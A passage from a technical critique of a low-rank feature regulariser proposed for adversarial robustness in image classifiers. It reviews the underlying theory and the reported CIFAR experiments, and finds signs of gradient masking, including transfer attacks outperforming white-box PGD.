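| VGG-19, CIFAR-10, before the third-last fully connected layer | 512 (all) | 89.7% | 89.8% |
| | 10 | 89.65% | 89.79% |

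In VGG-19, an older convolutional network, ten directions are enough to preserve accuracy with or without the regulariser. In the two ResNets, keeping only ten directions reduces accuracy far more in the standard network than in the regularised one. For the ResNets, the premise therefore holds partly because of the regulariser.

Sanyal and colleagues also restricted the activation matrix to the images of one class and found that the largest singular value accounted for a very large share of the total. They take this as a sign that different classes use largely separate directions, but a large average feature vector within each class could produce the same result.

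The main objection is that a direction can have high variance without being relevant to the class. Suppose the first coordinate of every feature vector is +10 or −10 regardless of class, and the second is +1 for one class and −1 for the other. The first direction then accounts for 100/101, or about 99%, of the summed squares but contains no information about the class. PCA would keep that direction and discard the useful one. The LR regulariser is less prone to this problem because the network also minimises the classification loss, which would rise if the second coordinate were lost. It can still discard information that isn't needed to predict the training labels, as its lower accuracy on the fine classes of CIFAR-100 suggested.

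### The directions that attacks use

The result reversed when Sanyal added the MNIST components from the lowest variance up. Accuracy then rose faster for the adversarial labels than for the correct labels of clean images. The thesis concludes that attacks exploit these "un-principal" components, and that a network should therefore learn features without them.

The experiment does not fully establish this claim, because it measures accuracy only on the images used to fit each classifier. It also analyses pixels, whereas the regulariser acts on features. The network may turn a change along a low-variance pixel direction into a change along a high-variance feature direction.

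The adversarial label may also be easy to read from the low-variance components simply because clean images vary so little there. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, report that 153 principal components account for 95% of the variance of MNIST. If an attack spread its perturbation evenly over all 784 directions, 80% of the perturbation's squared length would fall in the other 631, where clean images have only 5% of their variance. The perturbation would stand out there even if those directions did nothing to fool the network. A more direct test would split each perturbation into its high-variance and low-variance parts, add each part to the clean image separately, and count the network's errors.

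There is also a reason to expect the opposite in feature space, at least at the final layer. This layer computes the score of class c as v_c · a, where a is the feature vector and v_c the weights for that class. The shortest change to a that lets class c overtake the correct class y points along v_c − v_y. Gradient descent builds these weights by adding multiples of the training features, so apart from their starting values, the weights lie in the same subspace as the features. For example, suppose the features of two classes are close to (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), with small variations in the third coordinate, and the two scores are the first two coordinates. An attacker has to move the features from the first point towards the second, and deleting the third coordinate doesn't prevent this.

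Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation*, found that adversarial perturbations are themselves close to low rank. Their theoretical argument uses the Jacobian J, the matrix of derivatives of every class score with respect to every input value. It has one row per class. If the scores change linearly near an image x, and the correct class y leads its closest rival k by m, then the smallest ℓ2 perturbation that closes the gap is

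δ = m · w / ‖w‖², where w = J_k − J_y

With a lead of 2 and w = (3, 4), this gives δ = (0.24, 0.32), which has length 0.4. Since w is the difference between two rows of J, the perturbation lies in the row space of J. For CIFAR-10 this space has at most 10 dimensions, while the input has 3,072. Each gradient in an iterative attack is also a combination of the rows of J. However, the ℓ∞ version of PGD steps along the vector of the gradient's signs, which generally lies outside this space. The Jacobian also changes from image to image and from step to step, so the perturbations of a whole dataset could together have a much higher rank.

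Liu and colleagues treated each colour channel of an image as a matrix of pixels and compared its singular values before and after an attack. They used 1,000 images, two attacks and several architectures. About 70% of the relative changes were close to zero on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and about 80% on CUB-200, a dataset of bird species. Rank here describes the pattern within one image, not the variation of features across a dataset. An image of plain horizontal stripes, for example, has rank 1.

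Neither the theory nor the measurements support the premise that attacks use low-variance directions. A perturbation can occupy few directions without those directions having low variance. The row space of the Jacobian contains the directions to which the class scores respond, so if the scores depend mainly on high-variance features, a successful attack will change those features. The 2026 result is therefore at least as compatible with attacks inside the retained subspace as with attacks outside it.

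### Clean features and attacked features

The LR regulariser makes the features of clean images low-rank, with almost no variance outside the leading directions. But its projection loss, L_c, penalises the distance between the features and a learned low-rank subspace only for clean training images, not attacked ones.

Features can have low rank on clean training data and still change greatly under a small attack. Suppose a network has two inputs, s and t, and computes the features h(s, t) = (s, 50t). If t is zero in every training example, all clean features lie on the first axis, so their rank is 1 and the projection loss is zero. But an attacker who changes t from 0 to 0.1 moves the second feature from 0 to 5.

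Melamed and colleagues proved that something similar happens with inputs. They studied networks with one hidden layer of m ReLU units and a single output whose sign gives the class. Each training input has d values, but the inputs all lie in a linear subspace, with q dimensions perpendicular to it. Gradient descent updates a hidden unit's weights by adding multiples of the training inputs, so the part of the weights perpendicular to the subspace keeps its random starting values. Those values have no effect on clean data, but they make the output respond to input changes perpendicular to the subspace.

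Their first theorem puts a lower limit on this response. With standard random starting weights, and with probability at least 1 − e^(−q/16), the perpendicular part of the gradient of the output with respect to the input has length at least

√( k·q / (2·m·d) )

where k is the number of hidden units that are active for the input in question. Consider inputs with 784 values that lie in a 32-dimensional subspace, so that q = 752. If half of the hidden units are active, the limit is 0.49. An input whose entries have a typical size of 1 has length 28, and a perpendicular change of length about 2 would be enough to cancel an output of 1 if the network stayed linear over that distance. If the data occupied half of the input dimensions, the limit would be 0.35. The fewer dimensions the data occupy, the larger the guaranteed gradient.

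A large gradient does not prove that an adversarial example exists, because the output may level off before it changes sign. Melamed and colleagues' second theorem proves that one exists under stricter conditions. The same perpendicular direction flips the prediction for any input in the subspace, provided enough of the right hidden units are active. Only the sign and length of the perturbation depend on the input. The proof requires q to be at least 32(m − 1) log(m²d), which allows no more than three hidden units in the example with 784 inputs. They describe this condition as a limitation of their proof technique.

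They also offer two remedies, starting from smaller random weights and using ℓ2 regularisation (weight decay). Weight decay multiplies the untrained part of the weights by 1 − ηλ at every step, where η is the step size and λ the penalty strength. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, less than 1% of that part is left after 100,000 steps. In an experiment with a three-layer network on MNIST images projected onto 32 dimensions, smaller starting weights in the first layer increased the distance that perpendicular and unrestricted attacks needed, but made almost no difference to attacks confined to the data subspace, which resemble ordinary variation in the data.

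The theorems concern low-dimensional data, not low-dimensional features. A network can map images that vary in thousands of directions to features on a line, and inputs on a line can produce features of higher rank after a ReLU. The LR regulariser doesn't change the images, so the theorems don't show that it makes a network less robust. The theorems apply approximately to any network trained on images, since 216 principal components account for 95% of the variance of CIFAR-10.

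The mechanism behind the proofs does carry over to the layers after the regularised one, because the features are those layers' training data. A 1-LR network has the regulariser at a single layer, and only the final linear layer comes after it. Once the features lie in the learned subspace, the classification loss no longer updates this layer's weights in the perpendicular directions. Unless weight decay shrinks them, those weights keep their values from earlier training, which for Sanyal and colleagues included 50 passes through the training data without the regulariser. If an attack pushes the features out of the subspace, the leftover weights turn the displacement into a change in the class scores. In the theorems, however, the attacker changes the input directly in the perpendicular directions, whereas an attacker of a 1-LR network has to find an image change that the earlier layers convert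 into such a displacement.

### Sensitivity within the subspace

Even if attacked features never left the subspace, a small change to the image could still move them a long way inside it. Consider the feature map

h(x) = (cos(K w·x), sin(K w·x), 0, …, 0)

where w is a fixed direction of length 1 and K a positive number. All feature vectors lie in the plane of the first two coordinates, so their rank is at most 2. They all have length 1, because cos² + sin² = 1. The projection loss L_c can therefore be zero, and so can L_n, the term that penalises features whose length differs from 1. This holds for every K.

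The map becomes more sensitive as K grows. Moving the input a distance t along w rotates the feature vector by an angle of Kt, so moving it π/K gives a half turn, which negates the vector. This distance is 3.14 for K = 1 and about 0.031 for K = 100, one-sixteenth of the usual ℓ2 radius of 0.5 on CIFAR-10. If w has equal entries for all 3,072 colour values, raising 444 of those values by one level is enough for a half turn at K = 100.

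A low classification loss does not rule out a large K either. Suppose every image of one class has w·x = 0 and every image of the other has w·x = π. With K = 1, the two classes have features (1, 0, …, 0) and (−1, 0, …, 0). With K = 101, the second angle is 101π, which is fifty full turns and a half turn, so both classes have the same features as before. All the training losses are unchanged, but the distance that reverses a feature vector has fallen from 3.14 to 0.031.

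Images in a real class vary more than this. If w·x varied by 0.03 within a class, then with K = 101 the features of that class would spread over almost half of the circle, and the classification loss would rise. Natural variation in the data therefore discourages extreme sensitivity, but only along directions in which the training images vary.

Measurements suggest trained networks do better than the worst case. Sanyal and colleagues attacked ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. For each perturbation, they compared the relative change in the image with the relative change in the feature vector just before the final layer. For comparable changes in the image, the features of regularised networks changed considerably less than those of the standard network.

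This is direct evidence for the premise that the remaining directions are no more sensitive, but it covers only the perturbations that the attacks found. A stronger attack might find image changes that the network does not dampen. The measure also shows how far the features move, but not in which direction. A 5% displacement towards another class may cause an error, even though a 20% displacement that leaves the class scores unchanged is harmless. The measure also doesn't separate displacement inside the subspace from displacement out of it, so it can't show whether attacked features stay near the clean features' subspace.

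Sanyal and colleagues also measured the "layer cushion", a quantity from earlier work on why networks generalise to new data. For a layer with weight matrix W and an input z to that layer, they compute

‖Wz‖ / (‖W‖_F · ‖z‖)

where ‖W‖_F, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The cushion of the layer is the smallest such ratio over the training set. A high ratio means that the input lies along directions that the layer amplifies strongly. For example, let W multiply the first coordinate by 3 and leave the second unchanged, so that ‖W‖_F = √10. The input (1, 0) has a ratio of 3/√10, or 0.95, and the input (0, 1) has a ratio of 1/√10, or 0.32. Random noise of length 1 leaves this layer with a typical length of √5, or 2.2. That is smaller than the output of 3 for the first input but larger than the output of 1 for the second.

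On CIFAR-10, the ratios were highest for regularised networks, lower for the standard network, and lowest for one with random weights. Only the 2-LR network, which has a second regulariser after the third of the four ResNet blocks, had clearly higher ratios at the end of that block. Because the increase appeared where the second regulariser was added, it is more plausible that the regulariser caused it.

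The cushion limits the effect of attacks as well as random noise. No perturbation can grow by more than a factor of ‖W‖_F, so a layer with cushion μ can increase a perturbation's relative size by at most a factor of 1/μ. But this limit is too loose to explain robustness in a deep network. An input in a random direction to a layer with 512 inputs has a ratio of about 1/√512, or 0.044, which allows a 23-fold increase. Two such layers allow a 512-fold increase. Neither L_c nor L_n gives a tighter limit.

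### Simple features and vulnerability

Some theoretical work suggests that a preference for few, simple features can make a network less robust. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) analysed two-layer ReLU networks trained by gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Each example has d values and comes from one of k clusters, and each cluster belongs to one of two classes. The cluster centres have length √d and are nearly perpendicular to one another. If training reaches a low enough loss, the network converges towards a solution that classifies new examples well, but a perturbation of order √(d/k) can fool it if each class has a fixed share of the clusters. This holds for any number of hidden units, even though some network classifies the same data correctly and withstands perturbations of order √d.

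Their robust network has one hidden unit for each cluster. Unit j computes ReLU(4μⱼ·x/d − 2), where μⱼ is the centre of cluster j. At its own centre the unit outputs 4 − 2 = 2. At a perpendicular centre the input to the ReLU is −2, so the unit outputs 0. The network's output adds the units of one class and subtracts those of the other. A non-robust network can instead use one unit per class, with weights along the class's average direction, which responds equally to all of that class's clusters.

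Both networks classify the centres perfectly, but their hidden features have very different ranks. With 10,000 input values and 100 perpendicular clusters, divided equally between the classes, they compare as follows:

| | One unit per cluster | One averaged unit per class |
|---|---|---|
| Rank of the hidden features of the 100 centres | 100 | 2 |
| Smallest ℓ2 change from a centre that brings the output to zero | 50 | 10 |

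In this example, the averaged network has low-rank features but is less robust, because its output is sensitive to all 100 cluster directions at once and an attacker can combine small changes along each of them. In the other network, only one unit is active near each centre, and the attacker has to change the input along that cluster's own direction.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, later proved that gradient descent learns such averages in a similar setting. They assumed exactly perpendicular clusters, small starting weights and a fixed output layer, and followed the training process instead of only its end point. Each hidden unit's weights converged to a nearly equal average of cluster centres. When they trained the network to identify the individual clusters and then combined its answers into two classes, it became robust to perturbations of order √d. They report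 that more detailed labels also improved robustness in experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

Sanyal's thesis contains a similar result. A ResNet-50 was trained on the 100 fine classes of CIFAR-100, and its scores were added up within each of the 20 broad classes. Under PGD, this network made fewer errors than one trained directly on the broad classes, at every perturbation radius tested. In a separate experiment on two-dimensional data, trained networks produced smoother class boundaries than a nearest-neighbour classifier, and these boundaries passed closer to the data. Sanyal hypothesises that a bias towards simplicity partly explains why neural networks are vulnerable. This hypothesis is in some tension with the argument for low-rank features, since the regulariser favours a simpler arrangement of the features.

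Liu and colleagues also describe earlier work by Nar and others, which showed that low-rank features in the training data lead to smaller margins when a classifier minimises the cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for classification. Margins are the distances between training points and the classifier's decision boundary. The final layer of a 1-LR network may also have smaller margins, because the features it learns from are low-rank by design.

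None of these results concerns a network trained with the LR regulariser, and they do not imply that low rank is harmful at every layer. The robust network in the cluster example has hidden features of rank 100, but its output is a single number, which has rank 1. If that number were fed into a further layer, that layer's features would be low-rank and the network would be just as robust. A network can therefore have a low-rank penalty near its output and still keep the clusters apart in earlier layers. The risk to robustness is greater when the penalty acts on an earlier layer and its target rank is too small to represent the clusters separately. For the 2-LR network, the target was 500 dimensions out of 16,384, and it is unknown how many distinct clusters a photograph dataset such as CIFAR-10 contains at that layer.

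## The robustness gains reported in experiments

Theory does not establish whether low-rank features make a network more robust, so the case for the LR regulariser rests mainly on experiments. Sanyal and colleagues conclude that the regularised features are robust to adversarial and random perturbations, and that the networks "significantly attenuate" the effect of input changes on the features. They also conclude that the features separate the classes better and allow "extreme compression" with little loss of accuracy. In a thesis, Sanyal adds that in practice the robustness comes without a trade-off in accuracy. Only some of the experiments behind these claims involve an attack on the network being evaluated.

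### Training and attack

The main experiments used ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Training used only clean images and lasted 350 passes through the data. For the first 50 passes the networks minimised only the classification loss L. After that they minimised

L + λ₁ · mean ‖Wᵀ(a + b) − (a + b)‖² + λ₂ · mean |1 − ‖a‖|

where a is the feature vector of a training image and the means run over a batch of 128 images. W is a square matrix of rank r and b is a shift, and training adjusts both of them together with the network. The middle term is the projection loss L_c and the last is the length term L_n. Without L_n, Sanyal saw networks shrink their features towards zero. Both λ₁ and λ₂ were 1.

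Gradient updates can raise the rank of W, so after every ten updates the algorithm replaces W with an approximation of rank r. The value of r was 100 for the layer before the final one and 500 for the layer before the last ResNet block. At that earlier layer W has 268 million entries, so a full singular value decomposition would take too long. The algorithm instead samples 1,000 columns and the matching rows, decomposes the resulting 1,000 × 1,000 matrix, and averages over several samples.

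The regulariser changed the two layers by very different amounts. Before the final layer of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, about ten singular values dominated even in the standard network, and the regulariser removed most of the small remainder. For ResNet-50 on the 20 broad classes of CIFAR-100, the variance ratio for r = 20 rose from 90% to 97%. Before the last block, only the 2-LR network had clearly low-rank features, while a 1-LR network still needed more than 1,000 singular values to reach a variance ratio of 99%. The 1-LR networks differ from standard ones mainly by a modest change at a layer that was already close to low-rank.

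The experiments used white-box PGD attacks in the ℓ∞ norm, with 7 or 20 steps and radii of 8/255, 10/255, 16/255 and 20/255.

### White-box accuracy

All figures are percentages of test images classified correctly:

| Dataset | Network | Training | Clean | 8/255, 7 steps | 8/255, 20 steps | 20/255, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | Standard | 95.4 | 43.1 | 31.0 | 4.5 |
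| | | 1-LR | 95.4 | 79.1 | 78.5 | 76.6 |
| | ResNet-18 | Standard | 94.6 | 40.9 | 26.7 | 2.3 |
| | | 1-LR | 94.9 | 48.0 | 31.3 | 15.7 |
| | | 2-LR | 94.5 | 54.7 | 37.6 | 23.6 |
| CIFAR-100, 20 broad classes | ResNet-50 | Standard | 85.8 | 37.2 | 29.9 | 13.3 |
| | | 1-LR | 85.8 | 45.3 | 38.7 | 29.8 |
| | ResNet-18 | Standard | 84.1 | 30.6 | 23.2 | 5.1 |
| | | 1-LR | 84.2 | 34.5 | 25.4 | 10.8 |
| | | 2-LR | 84.0 | 33.8 | 24.4 | 9.9 |
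| CIFAR-100, 100 fine classes | ResNet-50 | Standard | 77.2 | 27.8 | 21.8 | 7.6 |
| | | 1-LR | 77.7 | 28.8 | 23.6 | 16.5 |

Every regularised network did better under attack than its standard counterpart, and clean accuracy changed by at most half a percentage point. These tests therefore support the claim that the regulariser does not reduce clean accuracy.

The gains are very uneven, though. Under a 20-step attack at 8/255, ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 gained 47.5 points, while the other six regularised networks gained between 1.2 and 10.9. Sampling error alone could explain the smallest gain, for 2-LR on CIFAR-100. If the attack covered all 10,000 test images, a difference of 1.2 points is about two standard errors, before allowing for variation between training runs. The tables give one figure per setting and no range over repeated runs.

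Sanyal and colleagues highlight their CIFAR-10 result at a radius of 16/255, where the regularised ResNet-50 was nearly ten times as accurate as the standard one, at 77.0% against 7.8%. Much of that ratio is due to the standard network's low accuracy at this radius. At 8/255 the regularised network was 2.5 times as accurate, and on the broad classes of CIFAR-100 it was twice as accurate at 16/255.

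They also observe that the deeper network is more robust, consistent with what Mądry and colleagues had found about network size, and that the regulariser widens the difference. On CIFAR-10, the standard ResNet-50 beats the standard ResNet-18 by 4.3 points at 8/255, while the 1-LR versions are 47.2 points apart. On CIFAR-100, the 1-LR versions are only 13.3 points apart, so depth alone can't explain the 1-LR ResNet-50's exceptional result on CIFAR-10. The dataset alone can't explain it either, since ResNet-18 gained little on the same images.

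The robustness gains do not track the change in rank. Adding a second regulariser at a layer whose features were far from low-rank improved robustness by 6.3 points for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 but reduced it by one point on CIFAR-100. The largest gain in the table came from regularising only the layer before the final one.

The exceptional network is also unusual in losing only 1.9 points when the radius grew from 8/255 to 20/255, whereas every other network in the table lost at least 7. An attacker who can change each colour value two and a half times as far should normally cause a much larger drop, so this result in particular needs confirmation from a stronger attack.

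A few of the published figures, none of them in the table above, look like copying errors. For the standard ResNet-50 on the broad classes, accuracy under seven steps falls to 29.8% at 16/255 and then rises to 34.1% at 20/255, the same value as at 10/255. On the fine classes with 20 steps, the standard network's accuracy is 17.7% at both 10/255 and 16/255.

### Pruning, normalisation and the bottleneck

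Sanyal and colleagues compared the LR regulariser with three methods that constrain the weights, using ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. Under a 20-step attack at 8/255, accuracy was 78.5% with the LR regulariser, 43.8% with spectral normalisation, 37.6% with stable rank normalisation and 31.0% for the standard network. The third method, SNIP, prunes individual weights. They set its sparsity ratio to 0.7, the highest it could reach without losing clean accuracy. The pruned network scored 14.5% under the same attack, less than half the standard network's accuracy, and 0.4% at 20/255.

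They infer that reducing the dimension of the features improves robustness much more than reducing the dimension of the weights. But the comparison uses the one configuration in which the regulariser did exceptionally well. The two normalisation methods gained 6.6 and 12.8 points over the standard ResNet-50, which is similar to the regulariser's gains on ResNet-18 of 4.6 points with one regularised layer and 10.9 with two. A comparison on ResNet-18 might have shown little difference between the approaches. The thesis repeats the comparison without spectral normalisation, the strongest of the three alternatives. Neither version includes an adversarially trained network.

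The evidence on the bottleneck layer comes from plots of ResNet-18's accuracy against perturbation size, measured relative to the size of the image. The regularised networks withstood about twice as much perturbation as the standard or bottleneck network before half of their predictions were wrong. Sanyal and colleagues report that training with the bottleneck often became very unstable, and that adding it late, as fine-tuning, reduced clean accuracy much more than their method did. These difficulties make the bottleneck network a weak test of whether low rank itself improves robustness, because a badly trained network may be fragile for other reasons.

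*A Singular Value Perspective on Model Robustness* (2020) tested a related idea by reducing the rank of the training images instead of the features. ResNet-50 networks were trained on low-rank versions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, then attacked with 20 steps of PGD at an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255. Training on lower-rank images improved robustness on ImageNet but not on CIFAR-10, and adversarial training did better on both. It also reduced accuracy: a network trained on ImageNet images of rank 100, which look identical to the originals, was 4.3% less accurate on the unmodified validation images. Low-rank images do not imply low-rank features, so the result does not contradict the gains from the LR regulariser, but it does show that the effect of rank on robustness can depend on the dataset.

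Sanyal's thesis contains three experiments that the paper lacks. Two are the MNIST test of high-variance and low-variance components and the batch version of the nuclear norm penalty. The third varied λ₁ and λ₂ over 1, 0.1 and 0.01. In all nine combinations, both penalty terms went to zero and the classification loss did not get worse. Sanyal takes this as a sign that the method needs little tuning. However, the experiment measured only the training losses, and accuracy under attack could still depend on the two weights. This is a real possibility because, in the nuclear norm experiment, a tenfold change in the penalty was enough to lose either the robustness or the clean accuracy.

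### Random noise

Sanyal and colleagues also added random noise to CIFAR-10 test images. They selected each pixel with probability p and added a draw from a normal distribution to it, with a spread of 128/255, about half the colour range. The table gives accuracy in percent:

| p | ResNet-50, standard | ResNet-50, 1-LR | ResNet-18, standard | ResNet-18, 1-LR | ResNet-18, 2-LR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
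| 0.4 | 69.7 | 75.1 | 57.7 | 75.1 | 74.1 |
| 0.6 | 26.1 | 34.2 | 27.3 | 33.0 | 35.5 |
| 0.8 | 12.6 | 15.8 | 13.0 | 15.2 | 16.4 |
| 1 | 11.3 | 13.0 | 7.2 | 11.0 | 11.5 |

The regularised networks did better at every noise level, most clearly at p = 0.4 and p = 0.6. With noise on every pixel, all five networks were close to 10% accuracy, the level expected from guessing among ten classes.

These results support the idea that low-rank features have a denoising effect, but resistance to random noise is a much weaker property than resistance to an attacker, because random changes to thousands of colour values mostly cancel out, while an attacker chooses changes that add up.

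The measurements also show higher accuracy under random noise than under adversarial perturbations. If 128/255 is the standard deviation, the noise at p = 0.4 has a typical ℓ2 length of about 17.6, and the 1-LR ResNet-18 still classified 75.1% of images correctly. A PGD perturbation at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 has an ℓ2 length of at most 1.74, about a tenth of the noise's length, but it reduced the accuracy of the same type of network to 31.3%.

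Gains against noise did not predict gains against PGD. With noise at p = 0.4, the regulariser added 17.4 points for the 1-LR ResNet-18 and 5.4 for ResNet-50. Under 20 steps of PGD at 8/255, it added 4.6 points for ResNet-18 and 47.5 for ResNet-50. If a single denoising mechanism produced both kinds of robustness, the two sets of gains would probably be more alike.

### Compression

When Sanyal and colleagues reduced ResNet-50's 2,048 features to five principal components, the regularised network still achieved 72% accuracy on the broad classes of CIFAR-100, compared with 48% for the standard network. This compression could reduce the space needed to store feature vectors, for example for searching a large collection of images, by a factor of about 400.

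Sanyal and colleagues also shortened the 2-LR ResNet-18 by replacing its last block and final layer, which together have 8.4 million parameters, with a single linear classifier on the 16,384 features before that block. The classifier has about 164,000 parameters, or 2% as many, and reached 91.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10. They describe the loss of accuracy as less than one percentage point, which matches the 92% clean accuracy given for the 2-LR network in the first version of their paper. The later table of PGD results gives 94.5%, which would make the loss 3.4 points, so the compression figures probably come from an earlier set of networks.

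These tests involved no attack. The classifiers were fitted to the features of clean images and scored on the features of other clean images, which measures how few numbers are enough to identify the class, not how far an attacker can shift those numbers with a small change to the image. For example, with the rotating feature map, one number per image separates the two classes perfectly at both K = 1 and K = 101, so the features compress equally well. But reversing a feature vector at K = 101 takes only about a hundredth of the input change needed at K = 1.

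### Max-margin classifiers on the features

A max-margin classifier, such as a support vector machine, is a linear classifier that keeps the training examples as far from its decision boundary as possible. Sanyal and colleagues fitted such classifiers to the features of trained ResNet-18 networks, in effect replacing the network's final layer or layers. They then tested whether images that had fooled the original network also fooled the new classifier.

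They used three attacks. DeepFool repeatedly treats the network as linear near the current image and steps towards the closest decision boundary. The least-likely-class attack steps towards whichever class the network considers least probable, and the third attack is essentially PGD. The table shows how many of the resulting images the max-margin classifier got right, in percent:

| Features from | Network used to make the images | DeepFool | Least-likely class | PGD |
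|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-LR | 2-LR | 43 | 55 | 55 |
| 1-LR | 1-LR | 38 | 35 | 48 |
| Standard | Standard | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 2-LR | Standard | 44 | 50 | 48 |
| 1-LR | Standard | 29 | 31 | 33 |

Sanyal and colleagues conclude that the max-margin classifiers are significantly more robust than the networks they came from, especially with the regulariser. The experiment can't establish this, because no attack used the max-margin classifier's own scores. Even in the rows where the same network was used to extract the features and generate the adversarial images, the attack followed the gradients of that network's original output and stopped once that output was wrong.

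Such images have usually only just crossed the original boundary, so a slightly different boundary will classify many of them correctly. Suppose the features lie on a line, with a clean image at +1, the original boundary at 0 and the max-margin boundary at −0.1. If an attack stops at −0.05, the network misclassifies the image but the new classifier does not. The new boundary is only 10% further from the clean image than the original one, so the new classifier is scarcely harder to fool, but it would score 100% on a test set of such images.

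The standard network's classifier had a harder test. Sanyal and colleagues computed its adversarial images with the standard network's gradients but, to make the amount of perturbation comparable, stopped only when the images also fooled the 1-LR network. By then, many of the images would have been so far past the standard network's own boundary that a small shift of that boundary would not change how they were classified. One would therefore expect the scores of 1% to 4% even if the max-margin step improved all the networks equally.

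PGD could have attacked the combined classifier directly, without modification. The max-margin classifier's scores are weighted sums of the features, and principal component analysis, where it was used, is also linear, so the gradient of the scores can pass back through the network to the image in the usual way.

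## Signs of gradient masking in the reported gains

PGD was run directly on the regularised networks, but its results are informative only if the networks' gradients pointed towards adversarial examples. Under gradient masking, the gradients do not, and a network that looks robust to PGD remains vulnerable to attacks that search in another way.

The published results for the LR regulariser show several signs of gradient masking, most clearly for the 1-LR ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the network with the largest gain.

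### How a saturated loss can stop an attack

PGD climbs the gradient of the loss, so it stalls wherever the loss is flat. The cross-entropy loss is flat when the network is very confident. With two classes, let m be the lead of the correct class, meaning its score minus the score of the other class. The loss and its slope are then

L = log(1 + e⁻ᵐ) and dL/dm = −1/(1 + eᵐ)

The size of the slope is 0.12 for a lead of 2, about 2 × 10⁻⁹ for a lead of 20, and about 10⁻⁸⁷ for a lead of 200. The smallest positive number in the 32-bit format that most networks use is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the last slope rounds to zero.

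Multiplying all the weights and biases of a network's final layer by 100 makes every score 100 times as large but keeps the scores in the same order. The network therefore makes the same prediction for every image and has the same adversarial examples. But if an image's top score led the next by 2, it now leads by 200, and the computed gradient is zero. PGD moves each colour value according to the sign of the gradient, and the sign of zero is zero, so the image never moves. The test then counts the image as robust at any radius.

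In the ℓ∞ version of PGD, this failure comes from rounding. It begins when the correct class's score leads by about 17, where the computed probability of that class becomes exactly 1 and the gradient no longer pushes its score down. Small gradients alone do not cause the failure, because this version uses only the gradient's sign, and a slope of 10⁻⁹ has the same sign as a slope of 0.1.

Ordinary training moves networks towards saturation. Sanyal explains that the cross-entropy loss can only approach zero if the scores grow without limit. The LR regulariser's length term keeps feature vectors close to length 1, but the final layer can still produce large leads by using large weights. Sanyal and colleagues don't report the leads or the sizes of the gradients, so saturation is only a possible explanation for their results.

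A gradient can also be large but misleading. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) plotted the loss of several CIFAR-10 networks along the direction of the gradient. In undefended networks, the loss rose quickly and stayed high. In networks with masked gradients, it rose sharply very close to the image and then fell. The gradient pointed towards a small local peak, while the region of high loss lay in another direction.

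### The warning signs

The standard guide to detecting masking is *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018). It covers nine defences from one year of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, all of which claimed white-box robustness without a certificate. Seven relied on masking that followed from their design, because they included operations without useful derivatives, added randomness, or chained so many computations that the gradients vanished or exploded. New attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other one partially. Four of the seven had been evaluated on CIFAR-10, and the attacks reduced their accuracy to between 0% and 9% at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.031 (about 8/255).

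A network trained with the LR regulariser has none of these design features, because after training it is an ordinary ResNet. Any masking must therefore have arisen during training. Athalye and colleagues list five behaviours that can also reveal this unintended kind:

- Single-step attacks succeed more often than iterative ones.
- Black-box attacks succeed more often than white-box attacks.
- Some images withstand an attack with no limit on the perturbation.
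- Random sampling inside the radius, with 100,000 points or more, finds adversarial examples where gradient-based attacks find none.
- A much larger radius does not make the attack much more successful.

An attack with no limit on perturbation size should always succeed because it can turn every image into the same uniform grey. Athalye and colleagues caution that their list of signs may not cover every case of masking.

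A reader can check for some of these signs in the published tables without running a new attack. This can show that an evaluation was unreliable, but it cannot measure how robust the networks are.

The 1-LR ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 clearly shows one sign of gradient masking, since its accuracy hardly fell when the radius increased from 8/255 to 20/255. Increasing the number of PGD steps from 7 to 20 at 8/255 lowered its accuracy by only 0.6 points, compared with 12.1 for the standard ResNet-50. One would expect this pattern if PGD could not move most of the images at all.

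Other signs of gradient masking remain untested for this network. Sanyal and colleagues give no single-step results for it, and their largest radius, 20/255, is less than 8% of the colour range. Their random-noise experiment is not a substitute for randomly sampling perturbations of the permitted size, because the noise was much larger.

### Transfer attacks against white-box attacks

A white-box attacker can do anything a transfer attacker can, including training a second network and using its gradients. The best white-box attack therefore lowers the network's accuracy at least as much as any transfer attack. If a white-box attack lowers accuracy less than a transfer attack does, it has missed adversarial examples.

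Sanyal and colleagues computed their transfer attacks on the standard network. The table gives the accuracy that remained after 20 steps of PGD, in percent. Bold type marks the cases in which the transfer attack did more damage:

| Network | Attack | 8/255 | 10/255 | 16/255 | 20/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50, 1-LR | White-box | 78.5 | 78.1 | 77.0 | 76.6 |
| | Transfer | **56.8** | **47.5** | **28.0** | **20.6** |
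| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, 1-LR | White-box | 31.3 | 25.4 | 17.9 | 15.7 |
| | Transfer | 60.8 | 51.0 | 31.5 | 23.6 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, 2-LR | White-box | 37.6 | 33.1 | 25.7 | 23.6 |
| | Transfer | 62.5 | 53.4 | 33.5 | 25.8 |
| CIFAR-100, 20 broad classes, ResNet-50, 1-LR | White-box | 38.7 | 35.8 | 31.5 | 29.8 |
| | Transfer | 46.2 | 38.8 | **25.4** | **20.9** |
| CIFAR-100, 100 fine classes, ResNet-50, 1-LR | White-box | 23.6 | 21.4 | 17.8 | 16.5 |
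| | Transfer | 32.8 | 26.4 | **15.0** | **11.7** |

On CIFAR-10, the transfer attack left ResNet-50 with lower accuracy than the white-box attack did at every radius, by 21.7 points at 8/255 and by 56 points at 20/255. The same happened at all four radii with seven steps. This network's true robust accuracy is therefore at most 56.8% at 8/255 and at most 20.6% at 20/255, far below the white-box figures that Sanyal and colleagues highlight.

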